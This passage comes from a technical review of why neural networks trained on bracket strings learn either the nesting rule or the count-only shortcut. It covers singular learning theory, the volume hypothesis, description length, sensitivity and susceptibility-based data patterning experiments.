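The cell's mechanism alone would suggest a different result, because Equal-Count needs only the count. The LSTMs apparently also learned some way to remember a negative depth, even though no training example required it. The result agrees with earlier studies that found recurrent networks more likely than transformers to learn rules based on nested structure.

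The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and the transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000. Even a network that scores 60% accepts four in ten of the strings that Nested rejects, and one that judged the withheld strings by their first bracket alone would score about 55%.

### First-Symbol

Eighteen transformers judged the withheld strings by the First-Symbol rule, and their judgments were nearly identical. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks trained with those two settings.

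First-Symbol cannot be the whole rule these networks followed in training. It correctly accepts all the nested strings, but about half of the "reject" examples also begin with an opening bracket, so it would be only about 75% accurate, whereas the 18 networks were at least 99% accurate in-distribution.

Li and colleagues explain this as leftover behaviour. A check on the first bracket is useful early in training, when the network cannot yet compare the totals well. The weights that implement the check remain after it stops being useful. On their account, the network suppresses the old check on familiar strings but not on the withheld ones. Weight decay would remove the check by shrinking weights that no longer reduce the loss, which would explain why First-Symbol appears only without weight decay.

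The networks' behaviour has a simpler description, though, which doesn't require them to switch rules. They may accept only strings that pass both Equal-Count and First-Symbol. This combined rule is right on every training string, and it gives the same answers as First-Symbol on the withheld strings because they all have equal counts. A one-layer transformer can implement it with one attention head that averages the brackets and another that finds the first one.

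The combined rule is compatible with the idea that the first-bracket check is a leftover. Once the network compares the totals exactly, the check doesn't change the result on any training example, and training without weight decay gives no reason to remove it. But the check then never causes an error in-distribution, so there is no need to suppose that the network suppresses it there.

The training histories give some support to the leftover account. Many one-layer networks that ended up following Equal-Count passed through a stage with a Nested score of about 55% after reaching 99% in-distribution accuracy. The researchers examined individual answers at five saved points in training and found that one-layer networks with scores between 54% and 56% almost always judged the withheld strings by their first bracket. A more direct test would be to switch on weight decay, train the 18 final networks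 further and see whether they came to follow Equal-Count.

Deeper networks also passed through scores near 55%, but their answers did not follow First-Symbol, so we cannot identify the rule from the score alone. A network that checks only a single bracket can score 55%, which could be mistaken for having half-learned nesting.

### When the rule settles

At the start of training, most networks rejected most withheld strings, so their Nested scores were high. These scores did not mean the networks had learned Nested, because a network that rejects everything scores 100%. The score is informative only when in-distribution accuracy is also high. Li and colleagues suggest that the early tendency to reject comes from the data, because randomly generated "reject" examples are much more varied than nested strings. The scores rarely stayed this high.

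The researchers counted a network as settled on Equal-Count if its Nested score stayed at or below 20% for more than 99% of the remaining training, and as settled on Nested if the score stayed at or above 80% for that long. They applied a similar test to in-distribution accuracy, with a threshold of 99%, and every network had passed it by 900,000 examples. Networks that learned Equal-Count could settle on it at about the same time as they passed the accuracy test, while those that learned Nested often settled on it long afterwards.

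Stopping a run as soon as its in-distribution accuracy levels off would therefore tend to favour Equal-Count. In-distribution accuracy gives no warning of this.

Only 53% of the transformers had settled on either rule by 975,000 examples, close to the end of training. Some of the others were one-layer networks using First-Symbol, but many were deeper networks whose scores were still changing or had stayed in the middle. Deeper networks also fluctuated more during training. Longer training might therefore have changed the final counts, which were taken after five passes through the data.

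### Late learning in English, and a later dispute

Researchers had seen the same kind of delay in English before these bracket experiments. In 2021 and 2022, two groups reported that ordinary transformers failed to learn rules based on sentence structure when a rule based on word order also fit the training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that those groups had stopped training too early.

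The two tasks were turning statements into questions and changing past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should agree with "zebra" and become "smiles", but a network that relies on the nearest noun would produce "smile". The training data contained only sentences for which both rules give the same answer.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds at each depth. On the question task, the training loss stopped falling after about 10,000 steps. Average accuracy on sentences that separate the rules was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense when the earlier researchers would have stopped training. With longer training, the average reached about 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect. Murty and colleagues called this *structural grokking*, after *grokking*, the existing term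 for when a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

The networks trained for much longer than those in the bracket experiment, making 24 passes through the data rather than five. Training took 300,000 steps, with eight examples per step and 100,000 examples in the training set.

The share of seeds that crossed 80% accuracy also depended on network depth. It was highest at intermediate depths and low for very shallow and very deep networks. Li and colleagues compare this result with their own inverted U, although the English experiments covered a wider range of depths.

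Murty and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The test strings had patterns of opening and closing that did not occur in training, and the score measured whether the network chose the right type of closing bracket. Accuracy on this task also improved late, when the networks learned to match bracket types in unfamiliar patterns. The task doesn't test Nested against Equal-Count, because counting brackets without regard to order was not a rival solution.

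In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) repeated the English experiments with 50 seeds per dataset and explained the delay differently. The question dataset contains a second task, in which the network copies a statement. Some of these statements have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Such sentences never appear in the question task, so they do not directly show which auxiliary to move.

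The copying examples still had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. When Qin and colleagues removed the copying task, none of the networks trained from 50 random seeds learned the structural rule. The same happened when they kept the task but used only sentences with no interrupting clause. When every copied sentence had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured the structural rule. In-distribution accuracy was 100% in all three conditions.

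They then mixed the two kinds of copied sentence in different proportions. Many runs became unstable, with accuracy on the distinguishing sentences swinging up and down throughout training while in-distribution accuracy stayed constant. Every stable run ended at 0% or 100% on those sentences. On their account, late learning happens when some of the data favour one rule and some favour the other; otherwise, the network learns one of the rules straight away.

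This explanation is consistent with late learning, but it undermines the idea that longer training alone leads to the structural rule. When nothing in the dataset favoured that rule, none of 50 runs produced it after 300,000 steps. The instability also makes the depth results of Murty and colleagues harder to interpret. They report how many seeds eventually crossed 80%, and an unstable run could cross that threshold and then fall back.

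It is less clear whether competition explains the delay for brackets. The bracket training set has no second task, so any competition must be between strings within the same accept-or-reject task. Nested may simply take longer to learn because it needs more computation than Equal-Count.

Findings also differ on whether the training objective matters. According to Qin and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers learned the structural rule only when they trained as language models, predicting every word in turn. But the bracket classifiers learned from a single accept-or-reject label per string, and 28 of them still reached a Nested score of 90%, so a language-modelling objective is not necessary for brackets. The tasks are different enough that both findings could be right.

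## Why does training prefer one perfect fit over another?

Nested and Equal-Count both label every string in Li and colleagues' training set correctly, so training accuracy cannot explain why one network learns Nested and another with the same settings learns Equal-Count. The usual explanation is that training favors the simpler rule, but researchers have defined "simpler" in several ways, and which of these two rules is simpler depends on the definition.

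The bracket experiments test these definitions. Two-layer transformers tended towards Nested more than three-layer ones did, and weight decay shifted the two groups in opposite directions. Changing only the seed could also change which rule a model learned.

### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, treats learning as Bayesian inference over a network's weights. It starts with a prior density over weight settings and multiplies it by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on n training examples. The total over a region of weight space, divided by the total over the whole space, is the posterior probability that the weights lie in that region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of its total, so low free energy means high probability. Wang and Murfet give Watanabe's approximation for a region around a local minimum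 w*. Without the terms that grow more slowly than log n, it is

F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ(w*) · log n

The first term measures fit. It grows in proportion to n, so with enough data any fixed difference in loss outweighs everything else. The second term measures how tightly the solution constrains the weights, and λ is the *local learning coefficient*. The weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region. For small ε, halving ε shrinks the volume of this region by a factor of 2^λ.

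If the loss rises as w² in a single weight, halving ε shrinks the permitted interval by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If it rises as w⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss rises quadratically in each of d weights, λ is d/2. A neural network can have a much lower λ, because many changes to its weights cancel out or leave its outputs unchanged.

For two solutions A and B, the formula gives log posterior odds in favour of A of

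n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n

At equal loss, the two solutions differ only in the second part, so the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient. If B's coefficient is higher by 2 and n is 200,000, the number of distinct strings in the bracket training set, the log odds against B are 2 × ln(200,000) ≈ 24.4, or about 40 billion to one.

Equal loss is a strict condition at this scale. A difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the log odds by 20, nearly as much as a gap of 2 in λ. Two networks that classify every training string correctly can still differ by that much, because the loss also depends on how confident their predictions are.

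### Why do separate runs still split?

The 100 networks that Wang and Murfet trained on the original data split into two groups. If every training run were a draw from this posterior, odds of 40 billion to one would make all the networks learn the same rule.

The gap in λ could be tiny. A gap of about 0.07 would give a 70–30 split, though at that scale the terms left out of the formula matter too. It would be quite a coincidence for two different algorithms to match so closely. The relevant n could also be smaller than the number of strings. Wang and Murfet scaled the loss as if n were 100 when they estimated λ. But a gap of 2 would still give odds of 10,000 to one, so an n of 100 doesn't explain the split either.

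The other possibility is that gradient descent does not sample the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between training and posterior sampling as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, not a theorem. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises some of the early evidence, in which a function's posterior probability, measured as its share of the randomly drawn networks that fit the data, correlated well with how often gradient training found it. But a correlation across many functions does not guarantee agreement on the odds between two particular ones. A true sampler would also have to move between the Nested and Equal-Count regions often enough to visit each in proportion to its probability, and little pushes a gradient run out of a region where the loss is already close to zero.

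The coefficient can still be informative even if the odds are wrong. Wang and Murfet have used it to choose training data that shift the share of networks learning each rule, which suggests that it captures something about training. They estimate it by starting from a trained network and taking gradient steps with added random noise, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting point. The more the average loss rises during these steps, the higher the estimate.

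The theory does not predict how depth should matter. Adding a layer changes the weight space and therefore both coefficients, which have to be measured. The coefficients would explain Li and colleagues' results if Nested had the lower one in most two-layer networks but not in three-layer ones. Wang and Murfet's comparison of coefficients across datasets doesn't test this, because all 15 of its networks had three layers and the same weight decay.

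The formula is equally uninformative about weight decay. If weight decay acts as a fixed prior favouring small weights, it affects only the terms left out of the formula, and its influence should fade as n grows. If it acts as part of the loss, it can move the minimum and change λ, but whether λ rises or falls again depends on the network. The formula also does not easily explain why Nested arrives late, because at exactly equal loss, more data only strengthens whichever preference the coefficients already give.

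### Volume in weight space

A related account considers the share of all weight settings that implement each rule. It uses an idealised learner called *guess and check*, which draws weights at random until they label the whole training set correctly. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) defines this learner as a draw from the uniform distribution over networks, restricted to those that fit the data, and contrasts it with a learner that may return any network that fits. Guess and check would choose Nested or Equal-Count in proportion to the share of weight settings that implement each.

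These volumes can differ enormously, so drawing weights uniformly does not give every function the same chance. Suppose Nested restricts ten more weights than Equal-Count does, each to a tenth of its range. Equal-Count then has 10¹⁰ times the volume. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for target functions that a narrow network can compute. A large network can contain a small one in many equivalent ways, and the weights the small one doesn't need can vary freely. If a random draw gives the target function with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p draws on average. The number of training examples it needs to generalise grows with log(1/p), which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

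Henry and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers. If the learner has D numbers per position and a network with only d could compute the target, the main term in the number of examples needed grows with D·d instead of D². A simple target therefore needs much less data for the same accuracy. But the guarantee covers only new strings from the same source as the training data, and both the general algorithm and the shortcut satisfy it there.

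The *volume hypothesis* says that gradient descent behaves somewhat like guess and check. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) formulates it as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different neighbourhoods mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. Experiments have given mixed results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein ran guess and check on tasks with up to 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than gradient descent. A 2026 study by another group, which used larger datasets and a method from molecular simulation, supported the hypothesis.

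Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) tested sizes in between. Their small image classifiers had weights that could only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite. Drawing networks at random until one fitted hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a random walk to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk flips a few weights at a time and avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every training image with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

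With 30 handwritten digits, their basic network scored 28.5% under random sampling and 58.7% under gradient descent. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed with more data, though not at every step. With 600 images, it was still 5 to 14 points across their networks and datasets.

After training on 200,000 bracket strings from the ambiguous source, the two kinds of learner could have identical in-distribution accuracy and still differ in how often they produce Nested. More images narrow the gap between learners partly by ruling out networks that do badly on similar images, but more of these strings never rule out either rule.

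Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is not the basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data. In their view, random weights are more likely to produce simple functions, so good solutions have large volumes when the target is simple. In the bracket task, this bias towards simplicity could just as easily favour the shortcut.

The volume account explains the differences between seeds better than a ranking of solutions does, because it predicts a mixture of outcomes. It is also consistent with the many two-layer networks that have middling Nested scores, since networks that follow neither rule exactly may occupy a lot of weight space. However, a mixture of Nested and Equal-Count again requires their volumes to be within a small factor of each other, and volumes can easily differ by many orders of magnitude. The account makes no prediction about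 depth without an estimate of the volumes at each depth. Weight decay makes small weights more likely, which would favour whichever rule is easier to implement with small weights, but that rule may differ between networks.

### Description length

The *minimum description length* principle measures simplicity in bits. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the length of a description of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of a description of the data once H is known. A network that predicts the data well makes the second part short, while one with many finely tuned weights makes the first part long.

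Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, applied this to aⁿbⁿ. They built by hand an LSTM with three hidden units whose saturated gates let it count correctly for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size to predict the next symbol, trying 3,360 configurations. The network with the best validation loss was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one *b* too few.

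Gradient descent may have failed to find the exact solution, but the objective also favored a different one. A network trained without early stopping reached an average loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the exact network's 0.358. In a finite sample, each length appears slightly more or less often than its true probability predicts, and a network can lower its loss by fitting these deviations. According to Lan and colleagues, El-Naggar and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that the optimal counting solution is not at a minimum of the usual losses for a simple ReLU recurrent network.

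Standard penalties on the weights made the problem worse. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest penalized loss Lan and colleagues found near the exact network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the best trained one. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from the weights of 127 and 254 they chose to saturate the gates, so the size of the gap mostly reflects this construction rather than counting in general. Still, any LSTM that counts accurately over long strings needs fairly large gate weights, and both penalties discourage them.

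Lan and colleagues then penalized the information in each weight instead of its size. They wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded the numerator and denominator in binary, with markers for their lengths. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.377, or 377/1000, takes 41. On this measure, the exact network scored about 3,920 and the best trained one about 5,880. The exact network also had the lowest score in the two-dimensional slice of weight space they searched, though a network with a lower score could exist elsewhere. Gradient descent cannot use this objective directly, because the code length jumps as the weights change. In earlier work, they had used evolutionary search instead and obtained networks that were correct on Dyck-1 strings of any length.

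For aⁿbⁿ, minimum description length favours the general algorithm, which has a shorter description than its rival, an imprecise counter that works only over a limited range. But it would favour Equal-Count, the shortcut, over Nested, the general algorithm. Both rules fit the accept-or-reject labels equally well, and Nested has the longer description, at least as a C-RASP program. Adding more ambiguous strings to the training set would not change that choice.

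*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a learner that minimises description length should switch from a shortcut to a better rule. If the better rule takes 100 more bits to describe but saves 0.01 bits per training example, it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 examples. In experiments on images of digits that also contained a coloured cue and a watermark, networks changed which features they relied on roughly as predicted. For Nested and Equal-Count, the saving per example is zero, so the theory never predicts a switch. This explains why more data of the same kind need not help, but not why some networks learned Nested anyway.

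*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) disagrees with Lan and colleagues about ordinary penalties. It argues that minimising the size of a network's weights is already a strong bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Lan and colleagues object that a small weight can carry a lot of information in its digits. The two positions may be compatible, because Lan and colleagues did not try to find the smallest weights that would implement their exact counter.

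The bracket results give mixed support to the idea that weight decay favours short programs. Weight decay moved the one-layer and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count, which fits the idea, but it didn't do this to the two-layer networks. A measure of program length that doesn't depend on the network can't explain this reversal.

### Sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a function on a string is the number of single-symbol flips that change its output. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin proposed that transformers have trouble learning functions with high average sensitivity. The standard example is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even, so every flip changes the answer. When attention averages over N symbols, flipping one changes the average by only about 1/N. The network has to amplify this small difference into a different answer, so small errors in the weights can change the loss a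 lot. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. Of the seven theories they compared about what transformers can do, Hahn and Rofin's was the only one concerned with learning.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, connect a function's sensitivity to its volume in weight space. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes the output. Functions without enough such strings occupy zero volume. Parity and First-Symbol have no such strings. First-Symbol's average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first symbol always changes its output.

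Both measures can be calculated exactly for the bracket rules. The table covers all strings of length 20. For comparison, it also includes Majority, the rule that more than half the symbols are of one chosen kind.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings on which no flip matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 20 | 0% |
| Equal-Count | 7.05 | 50% |
| Majority | 3.52 | 66% |
| First-Symbol | 1 | 0% |
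| Nested | 0.64 | 90% |

Nested is eleven times less sensitive than Equal-Count, even though it has to check every position. When a string has equal counts, any flip makes them unequal, so Equal-Count changes its answer. If that string was not nested, Nested rejects it both before and after the flip. Nested is not more sensitive than Equal-Count on any string.

So if average sensitivity determined which rule a transformer learns, transformers able to implement both rules would prefer Nested. The two-layer results fit this prediction, but the largest cluster of three-layer networks scored below 10%. Weight decay discourages the large weights that amplification often needs, so it should also help Nested at every depth where transformers can implement both rules, but at three layers it hurts Nested.

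Single flips are probably the wrong change for comparing these two rules. Swapping two brackets never affects Equal-Count, but it can turn `()()` into `())(` and change the result under Nested. Nested can also need more amplification than its sensitivity suggests. In a 40-symbol string, the smallest imbalance Equal-Count must detect shifts the average by 1/20. In the two-layer construction for Nested, a single violation near the end gives a signal of about 1/1,600. A network with moderate weights could miss such strings while rejecting most others, which may partly explain why so few networks scored exactly 100%.

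Kövér and colleagues' theorem guarantees fewer insensitive strings for networks with more layers. For networks with 64 numbers per position, like Li and colleagues', the guaranteed number is about N^26.5 with one layer, N^10.75 with two and N^5.5 with three. At length 40, the first two figures exceed the total number of strings, so the theorem can only apply to longer inputs. It therefore doesn't conflict with the 18 networks that judged short withheld strings by their first bracket. On long strings, it rules out neither Nested nor Equal-Count, because both have far more insensitive strings than it requires.

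### The route training takes

These accounts mostly compare finished solutions. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, networks with the same training strings, architecture and initial weights could learn different rules when the strings were presented in a different order. The order doesn't change the coefficients, volumes, description lengths or sensitivities of the two rules, so an account based on these quantities could at best predict the proportion of runs that learn each rule. Explaining a particular run requires looking at what the network learned first.

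For transformers, Equal-Count is probably a step towards Nested as well as a rival to it. Because both rules can use the same averages, a network could learn to compare the totals and later add a check for negative depth. It may add this check even when Equal-Count already fits the data because real networks count imprecisely. Among "reject" strings of length 20 with the smallest possible imbalance, 87.5% also have negative depth somewhere, so a network that counts imprecisely can lower its loss by checking for negative depth too. This advantage shrinks as the count becomes more precise, so the outcome could depend on how quickly the count and the depth check develop, and therefore on the seed. This conjecture would explain why Nested appears late, but nobody has tested it directly.

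Imprecise counting may also explain why none of the LSTMs learned Equal-Count. To follow that rule exactly, an LSTM has to count as accurately below zero as above it. The training data don't require this, because the strings it must accept never go below zero, and it will usually still reject the others correctly if its count is off. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous output, so they can easily behave differently once the count is negative. The count would then fail to return to zero on many withheld strings, and the LSTM would reject them without having learned Nested. A transformer that averages its inputs treats positive and negative depths alike, so it can learn exact Equal-Count more easily. Recording the LSTMs' cell values on the withheld strings would show whether they detect negative depth or just count inaccurately.

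## Can data favour the general rule without showing where the rules disagree?

The string `())(`, labeled "reject", contradicts Equal-Count. To add such a string, a designer has to know which shortcut to rule out and be able to produce examples it gets wrong. A designer can do both for brackets, but often not for other tasks. Training data might also affect which rule a model learns without contradicting either rule. Nested and Equal-Count both reject `(())))` and `))(())`, so neither string is evidence for one rule over the other. But a dataset with many strings of one kind could still make one of the rules easier to learn.

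Wang and Murfet tested this in January 2026. They replaced some of the "reject" examples in Li and colleagues' training set with other strings that both rules reject, and trained 100 new networks on each version. One replacement lowered the mean Nested score from 31% to 0.4%, and another raised it to 50%. They call their method *patterning*, in which the designer starts from the desired generalisation and works out which training data should produce it.

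### How one string affects a solution

Patterning relies on the free-energy formula. Under this formula, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. These coefficients depend on the data, so a designer who wants the model to learn Nested can look for data that lower Nested's coefficient or raise Equal-Count's.

To find such data, Wang and Murfet measure *susceptibilities*, which *Structural Inference* (2025) had used to study small language models. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an applied field. In a neural network, the applied change is a small shift in the training data. The response is the change in the average of some quantity φ(w) over weight settings near a trained network. The formula follows in four steps:

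1. Near a solution w*, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), where L is the average loss and β is a constant that sets how widely the posterior spreads.
2. Moving a small fraction h of the training weight onto a string x changes the loss to L(w) + h·(ℓ_x(w) − L(w)), where ℓ_x is the loss on x.
3. This multiplies the density at each w by e^(−nβh(ℓ_x(w) − L(w))), up to normalisation. Weight settings that do relatively badly on x become less probable.
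4. To first order in h, the average of φ changes by −nβh·Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L). Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility, χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L).

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, trace this result to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics, which connects a system's response to a disturbance with its fluctuations when undisturbed. The result saves a lot of retraining, because one set of noisy samples around a trained network gives an estimate of χ_x for every string of interest.

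Wang and Murfet choose the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*), as φ because they estimate the local learning coefficient by multiplying the average excess loss by nβ. They interpret a positive χ_x as a sign that more copies of x would raise the coefficient.

That interpretation is only approximate. The susceptibility tracks the excess loss on the original data, whereas the coefficient on a new dataset depends on the new loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its average loss is w², and its loss on x is 3w². Adding copies of x makes the average loss steeper, so the posterior narrows and the original excess loss falls on average. The susceptibility is therefore negative, but the coefficient is still 1/2 because the new loss is still a multiple of w². *Structural Inference* describes the susceptibility more loosely, as a kind of "rate of change" of the coefficient. To check whether a new dataset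 changes the coefficients as intended, one has to measure them again, as Wang and Murfet did.

### From susceptibilities to training weights

Measuring every training string at a Nested solution and at an Equal-Count solution gives two lists of numbers, χ^N and χ^EQ. If the designer changes the weight of string k by s_k, the responses at the two solutions are, up to a constant factor,

Nested: Σ χ^N_k · s_k

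Equal-Count: Σ χ^EQ_k · s_k

Wang and Murfet favour Nested by setting the first sum to −ε and the second to +ε, for a small ε. Two equations cannot determine thousands of weights, so Wang and Murfet choose the solution s with the smallest sum of squares. It must be a combination of the two lists, s = p·χ^EQ − q·χ^N, because any part of s perpendicular to both lists would increase the sum of squares without helping to satisfy either equation.

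Write a for the sum of squares of χ^N, c for the sum of squares of χ^EQ, and b for the sum of the products χ^N_k · χ^EQ_k. Substituting the combination into the two equations gives

p·b − q·a = −ε and p·c − q·b = ε

The solution is

p = ε(a + b)/(ac − b²) and q = ε(b + c)/(ac − b²)

If a = c, then p = q, and each string's change in weight is proportional to χ^EQ_k − χ^N_k, which Wang and Murfet call the *susceptibility gap*. Their derivation also assumes that b = 0, but when a = c, b affects only the overall scale. If a and c differ, the gap is an approximation.

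The theory therefore predicts that extra copies of a string will favour Nested if its gap is large and positive, and Equal-Count if its gap is large and negative.

### "Almost nested" and "almost equal" strings

Wang and Murfet measured 30 of Li and colleagues' two- and three-layer networks on 1,024 random training strings. They averaged the results for the three networks with the highest Nested scores, all about 91%, and for the three with the lowest, which were 0%, 0.1% and 11%. They then examined the strings where the two averages differed most and found two patterns.

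"Almost nested" strings are valid strings followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`, where the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. These strings had higher susceptibility at the Nested networks, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.

"Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their depth is below zero more often than above it. In `))(())`, the depth runs −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, −2. These strings had higher susceptibility at the Equal-Count networks, so adding them should favour Nested.

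The researchers described the patterns they saw and wrote a program to generate more strings of each kind, instead of training on the weights from the formula. They left out some correctly nested strings whose gaps were as extreme as those of the "almost equal" strings, because they could not see what these strings had in common. The bracket experiment therefore tests their interpretation of the susceptibilities more than it tests the formula.

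A separate experiment in the same paper did use measured values as training weights. It studied the *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that helps a language model continue a phrase from earlier in the text. In a three-million-parameter model, giving zero weight to the text most closely tied to this circuit almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Doubling or quadrupling that text's weight made it form sooner. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify influential data, but the experiment did not involve two rules that fit the data equally well.

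The bracket method also uses disambiguating examples, though not in the retraining data. The researchers chose their reference networks by Nested score, which they could calculate only from strings on which the rules disagree. A designer who could not produce such strings would not know which networks to compare.

### What happened after retraining

The table gives the make-up of each dataset and the mean score of its 100 networks.

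| Added strings | "Reject" examples removed | "Reject" examples added | Mean Nested score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| "Almost nested" | 36,600 | 18,300 strings, two copies each | 0.4% |
| "Almost equal" | 67,100 | 19,000 strings, four copies each | 50% |

The researchers reportedly added four copies of 19,000 strings to the last dataset, which makes 76,000 examples, 8,900 more than they removed. Either the dataset grew to about 208,900 examples, 52% of them labeled "reject", or one of the figures is wrong. A label imbalance this small probably did not cause the rise in the Nested score, but anyone repeating the experiment would need the correct numbers.

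The two interventions had very unequal effects. With "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, and their mean score was so low that none could have scored much above 40%. With "almost equal" strings, the mean rose by 19 points, but the outcome still depended heavily on the seed. If the runs were independent, this rise would be at least 2.7 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The evidence is a little weaker because the runs shared weight seeds and data orders.

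In this experiment, data that fit both rules reliably produced the shortcut but only made the general algorithm more common. The helpful strings had the smaller effect even though they made up about 70% of the "reject" examples in their dataset, compared with 37% for the "almost nested" strings.

Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare each kind of string was initially. About 0.5% of randomly generated strings are "almost nested" and about 3.7% are "almost equal", and they argue that adding a rarer kind has a larger marginal effect. This is plausible, since the change multiplied the share of "almost nested" strings among the "reject" examples by about 60 and the share of "almost equal" strings by about 16. But they tried only one amount of each. Training with several amounts would show whether the effect of "almost equal" strings levels off near 50% or keeps growing.

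### Did the theory predict the result for the right reason?

Wang and Murfet also measured how the new data changed the local learning coefficients of 15 of the original three-layer networks. With "almost nested" strings, the coefficients rose substantially in networks with high Nested scores and hardly changed in those with low scores, as the theory had predicted.

The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the coefficients of Equal-Count networks. Instead, the coefficients fell in all the networks, but much further in those with high Nested scores, so the difference still moved in Nested's favour. The retraining result is therefore consistent with the free-energy formula, but the susceptibilities did not correctly predict how the change would come about.

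The researchers suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a first-order approximation, a reasonable concern when new strings make up 37% or 70% of the "reject" examples. Another cause may be the gap between the susceptibility and the true change in the coefficient, which would remain even for very small changes to the data. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that susceptibility estimates approach the true values as the dataset grows. That result addresses sampling error but neither of these two problems.

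Susceptibilities measured on a finished network may also not predict how a new one will train. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that they describe a posterior around the current weights, not what the network does when training continues. Wang and Murfet measured them at the end of training and then trained new networks from random weights. Those networks could have settled on a rule long before they got near either measured solution.

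A simpler way of choosing strings might have worked as well. The experiment had no comparison group, such as randomly chosen strings whose counts differ by two, so we cannot tell how much the susceptibilities contributed. Measuring them on one network also took about as much computation as training five networks. The measurement used about 20 million forward passes (evaluations of the network on a single string) to cover 1,024 strings, while each original training run used one million examples, plus the extra computation needed for gradients.

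### A simpler explanation

The two kinds of string also differ in how much a depth check helps to reject them. In the two-layer construction for Nested, an "almost nested" string of length 20 gives an average error of 0.008, because its depth is negative only at the last two positions. The imbalance between opening and closing brackets gives a signal of 0.1, about 13 times larger. A network can reject these strings most easily by comparing the totals precisely, and a depth check then does little to reduce the training loss.

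"Almost equal" strings have the same imbalance but a much stronger depth signal. Wang and Murfet's recipe requires that, at every point in the string, the depth has been below zero at least as often as above it, so every "almost equal" string begins with a closing bracket. At length 20, this bracket alone adds 0.05 to the average error. (The reported frequencies support this strict reading. If the condition applied only to the whole string, at least 16% of random length-20 strings would qualify, but Wang and Murfet found 3.7%.) A network that counts imprecisely can reject these strings with even a crude depth check.

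This account agrees with the conjecture that networks learn a depth check because it compensates for imprecise counting. The account predicts the direction of both results without using local learning coefficients. One could test it by generating strings in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets always differ by two, and varying only how early and how often the depth is negative.

The score of 50% is also open to doubt, because about 85% of the "reject" examples in the "almost equal" dataset begin with a closing bracket, up from half in the original data. That makes First-Symbol a much more useful check during training. A network that combines it with Equal-Count scores about 55% on the withheld strings without having learned Nested. Wang and Murfet report that more networks implemented Nested, but they judged this by the Nested score. Calculating the score only on withheld strings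 that begin with an opening bracket would distinguish the combined rule from Nested, because it accepts all of those strings and Nested rejects them.

### Changing the mix of English sentences

Experiments on English grammar show a stronger effect in favour of the general rule. Qin and colleagues' work on copied sentences showed that a second task can influence how networks form questions. They also changed the training data for the tense task directly. In that task, one rule makes the verb agree with its subject, while the rival rule makes it agree with the nearest noun.

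They used sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinets are here", and sentences with a whole clause there (*centre embedding*), such as "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". These training sentences fit both rules because "keys" and "cabinets" are plural. In the test sentences, one noun is singular and the other plural.

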